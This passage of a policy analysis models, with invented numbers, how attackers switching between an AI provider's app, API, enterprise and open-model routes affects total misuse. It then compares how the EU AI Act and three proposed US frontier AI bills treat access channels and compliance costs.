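Here C is the model's capability, A is its autonomy, D is the possible damage in the field where it works, and K is the strength of the remaining controls. K falls as X rises, because opening access reduces the developer's ability to monitor and intervene. Two equally capable models can therefore carry different risks if one is available only through an API and the other can be downloaded, which is a good reason not to rely on capability alone. But Toh and Jain don't supply values for the formula, so a regulator couldn't use it to calculate how open a particular model should be.

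### What happens when attackers switch channels

The choice between uniform and channel-specific safeguards depends heavily on whether people who meet resistance in one channel try another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year each make one harmful attempt with a provider's model. Of these, 600 use the app, where 2% succeed; 300 use the API, where 5% succeed; and 100 use an enterprise account, where 1% succeed. The table shows the number of successes if the provider tightens one channel.

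| Situation | App | API | Enterprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safeguards | 12 | 15 | 1 | 28 |
| App cut to 0.5%, nobody moves | 3 | 15 | 1 | 19 |
| App cut to 0.5%, half the app users move to the API | 1.5 | 30 | 1 | 32.5 |
| API cut to 2%, nobody moves | 12 | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| API cut to 2%, half the API users move to the app | 15 | 3 | 1 | 19 |

Tightening the app's safeguards reduces successes from 28 to 19 if no users switch channels. But if half the app users move to the API, the total rises to 32.5, above the original 28, because each person who moves had a 2% chance of success in the old app and now has a 5% chance. The new safeguard increases total successes if more than a third of the app users (200 of 600) switch.

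The team that runs the app might not notice that the company's total had gone up, because successful misuse of its own product would have fallen by almost 90%, from 12 cases to 1.5.

Lowering the API's misuse success rate to the app's prevents the same nine successes, and attackers who switch to the app don't undo the gain because the app is no easier to misuse. In this example, a provider with time to fix only one channel should therefore usually start with the API, even though the app receives twice as many attempts.

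### Adding an open model

Now suppose the provider cuts the success rate to 0.5% in both the app and the API. If nobody leaves, the total falls to 5.5 successes: three through the app, 1.5 through the API and one through an enterprise account.

But anyone can also download an open model. It refuses nothing, but it is weaker than the provider's model, so only 1.5% of harmful attempts with it succeed. If half of the 900 app and API users switch to it, they succeed 6.75 times, and the total across all routes is 10. If all 900 switch, the total is 14.5. The open model undoes much of the provider's improvement, but the total is still only about half of the original 28.

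That remaining benefit depends on the open model being weaker. If a new version raises its success rate to 5%, and half of the 900 use it, the total rises to 25.75, close to its starting value. Open models are only about three to seven months behind, so the benefit may not last long.

The open model also limits the benefit of even stricter safeguards. With half the users gone, cutting the hosted success rate again, from 0.5% to 0.1%, would prevent only 1.8 more successes a year in the app and API. It would probably also block more honest requests, and some of the users who made them might leave for the open model too. The provider would record 3.25 successes whether the full total was 10 or 25.75, so it wouldn't see most of the remaining harm.

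### The easiest route sets the limit

The example suggests that safeguards against misuse don't have to be identical across channels, but that a provider gains little from making a strict channel stricter while attackers can easily use a lax one.

An attacker's chance of success through a route depends on both getting access and what happens afterwards. Suppose a vetted programme turns away 90% of malicious applicants, and half of those it admits succeed. An attacker who applies then has a 5% chance overall, the same as through the original API. The programme can therefore refuse far fewer requests than the API without being an easier route. If vetting stops only 80% of malicious applicants, the chance doubles to 10% and the programme becomes the easiest route. The provider should also consider how much harm a successful attacker could do, because a more capable model in the vetted programme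 might help them do much more damage.

Under this rule, a provider can still offer hospitals and students different terms, but it has to check that an impostor would have no better chance under the hospital terms than under the student terms.

The rule assumes that attackers compare routes and choose the best one, but many don't. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with revenge may give up when it refuses, and may never have heard of an API. If fewer than a third of the app's attackers would switch channels, tightening the app alone still reduces the total. Organised groups are much more likely to switch because they have money, skills and a continuing need. Large producers in Mexico, for example, kept supplying methamphetamine to the United States after limits on cold medicine closed many small American laboratories.

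Switching also takes effort, and some people who try it will get caught. A new developer account needs a payment method, which might match one the provider has already banned. In the example, 300 people moved from the app to the API. If 30% of them give up or are caught before they succeed, the total comes back down to 28. If more than 30% do, tightening the app has helped. A provider can catch more of them by sharing bans across its channels, so that someone it removes from the app can't open an API account with the same card.

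These percentages are hard to determine. The published comparisons of APIs and apps measured things like accuracy and refusals, not how often attackers succeed or what they do after a refusal. A provider could estimate switching by using payment details and device information to count how many of the users it blocks in one channel reappear in another within a month. This count would miss people who moved to a competitor or an open model, so it would be a minimum.

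The rule matters much less for safeguards that protect the user. People in distress don't usually choose a channel to avoid being asked whether they are safe, so the provider can add that question to its app without worrying that it will drive them to the API. Age limits are an exception, because teenagers do try to get around them.

### Company policy and European law

A company knows its own traffic and can change its safeguards quickly. Anthropic, for example, can withdraw its temporary zero-retention arrangement if customers misuse it, without waiting for a legislature. But a company can't control its rivals' channels, so if it tightens the safeguards on its API and another provider doesn't, attackers can switch between companies just as they switch between channels. Companies also lose business when they add restrictions that competitors don't. A law can reduce both problems by setting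 a minimum for everyone it covers, though it takes longer to pass and to correct.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

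The Act covers both models that people reach through an API and models they download, and it doesn't set separate safeguards for apps, APIs and enterprise contracts. However, developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. For less capable models, the Act therefore requires less documentation in the channel where the developer has the least control after release, which is reasonable if those models can't do much harm.

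The Commission may ask for API access to evaluate a model. Since a model can behave differently in an app, the Commission should also test the app before deciding that the public is safe.

### The American bills

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

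| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block a release |

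The differences that Hashim and colleagues describe concern who evaluates a model and who can stop it, not how it reaches users. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to dealing with access channels. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers all four channels. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists this version as referred to committee on 23 July. Similarly, an earlier bill would have prohibited any deployment of a covered model, including an open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

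The July version of the FRONTIER Act also accounts for the new risk that a new channel can create. It treats a significant change in how a company deploys a model as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further). The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model, with the results of the assessment. A company that launched a model through an API in January and released the weights in June would normally need two reports.

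However, the developer could publish the second report on the same day as the weights. That timing works for an API, because the provider can still respond if an outsider finds a mistake in the assessment, but it is too late for weights that people can download. A waiting period of even a few weeks between the report and the release would give other researchers a chance to object before the weights are released.

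The July version has a more lenient rule for one kind of access. If a company deploys a model under confidentiality for reasons of security or national security, it can delay the public report, as long as it gives the report to the regulator first. This would suit a confidential trial with a defence agency. The company must publish the report once it deploys the model without those confidentiality terms.

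The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also limits the argument that a release adds little because similar help is already available. The definition excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", and foundation models include general-purpose chat models. A developer could therefore point to a textbook, but apparently not to a rival's open model. This would help prevent a series of releases in which each company justifies its own by pointing to the previous one.

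The other two bills also raise the problem of access channels. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Any licensing law should make clear whether approval for an API also covers a later release of the weights. If one approval covered both, a company could get approval for the version with the most safeguards and then publish the version with the fewest.

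The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). That could discourage open releases more than hosted ones, since a developer can't correct a downloaded copy that starts causing harm. But liability for unintended actions may not help when a user deliberately directs a model to attack someone. The outline also includes civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The delay matters most for open models, because an emergency order can't undo a release.

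### Compliance cost as part of the design

Every safeguard costs money, but where the cost falls differs among the four policies. A company that offers each of three models through three hosted channels needs nine sets of safety tests if each channel has its own rules, and it has to repeat some of them after every update. The cost of user verification grows with the number of users. If a thorough check costs $200 per person, vetting 20,000 security researchers would cost $4 million, while vetting 10 million ordinary accounts would cost $2 billion. Uniform safeguards are cheaper to run but block more honest requests in channels where a looser rule would have been safe.

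The European Commission's proposal on drug precursors is an example of how a regulator can plan for these costs. The Commission expects simpler, digital procedures to save €25.27 million a year. According to the European Parliament, the savings come from merging the rules for internal and external trade, automating some obligations and handling procedures through a central electronic system. The savings would be about €6,300 a year for each of the roughly 4,000 active licences and registrations, although public authorities would get part of that. Small and medium-sized firms hold most of these licences and registrations, and a few thousand euros matters more to them than to a large chemical company.

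The same proposal also tightens the rules for designer precursors, so it shifts the burden from chemicals with a lot of lawful trade to those with almost none. An AI regulator could do the same by keeping checks light on everyday uses and concentrating its effort on abilities that few honest customers need.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act reduces costs in another way, by tying duties to a developer's size. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report when it deploys one. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent annual audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards and report at least every six months. A supporter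 quoted by the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, who introduced that version, praised it for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates" and sparing smaller companies red tape.

Size is an imperfect guide to risk, though. A small developer that publishes a capable model's weights creates a risk that nobody can reverse, yet it would have lighter duties than a large company that offers a similar model only through an app. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its July version lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing, more of those models could fall below the threshold. Toh and Jain recommend using computing only as a first filter and using tests for dangerous abilities to decide the important cases. Such tests would cost small developers more, so a government that required them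 might need to pay for some of them.

Different laws in different places add further costs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that US states and other countries disagree on key definitions and on how far their rules should reach. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, and California has proposed its own emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company that had to follow several sets of rules might find it cheapest to apply the strictest one to all its customers, which would give it nearly uniform safeguards even if no legislator had asked for them.
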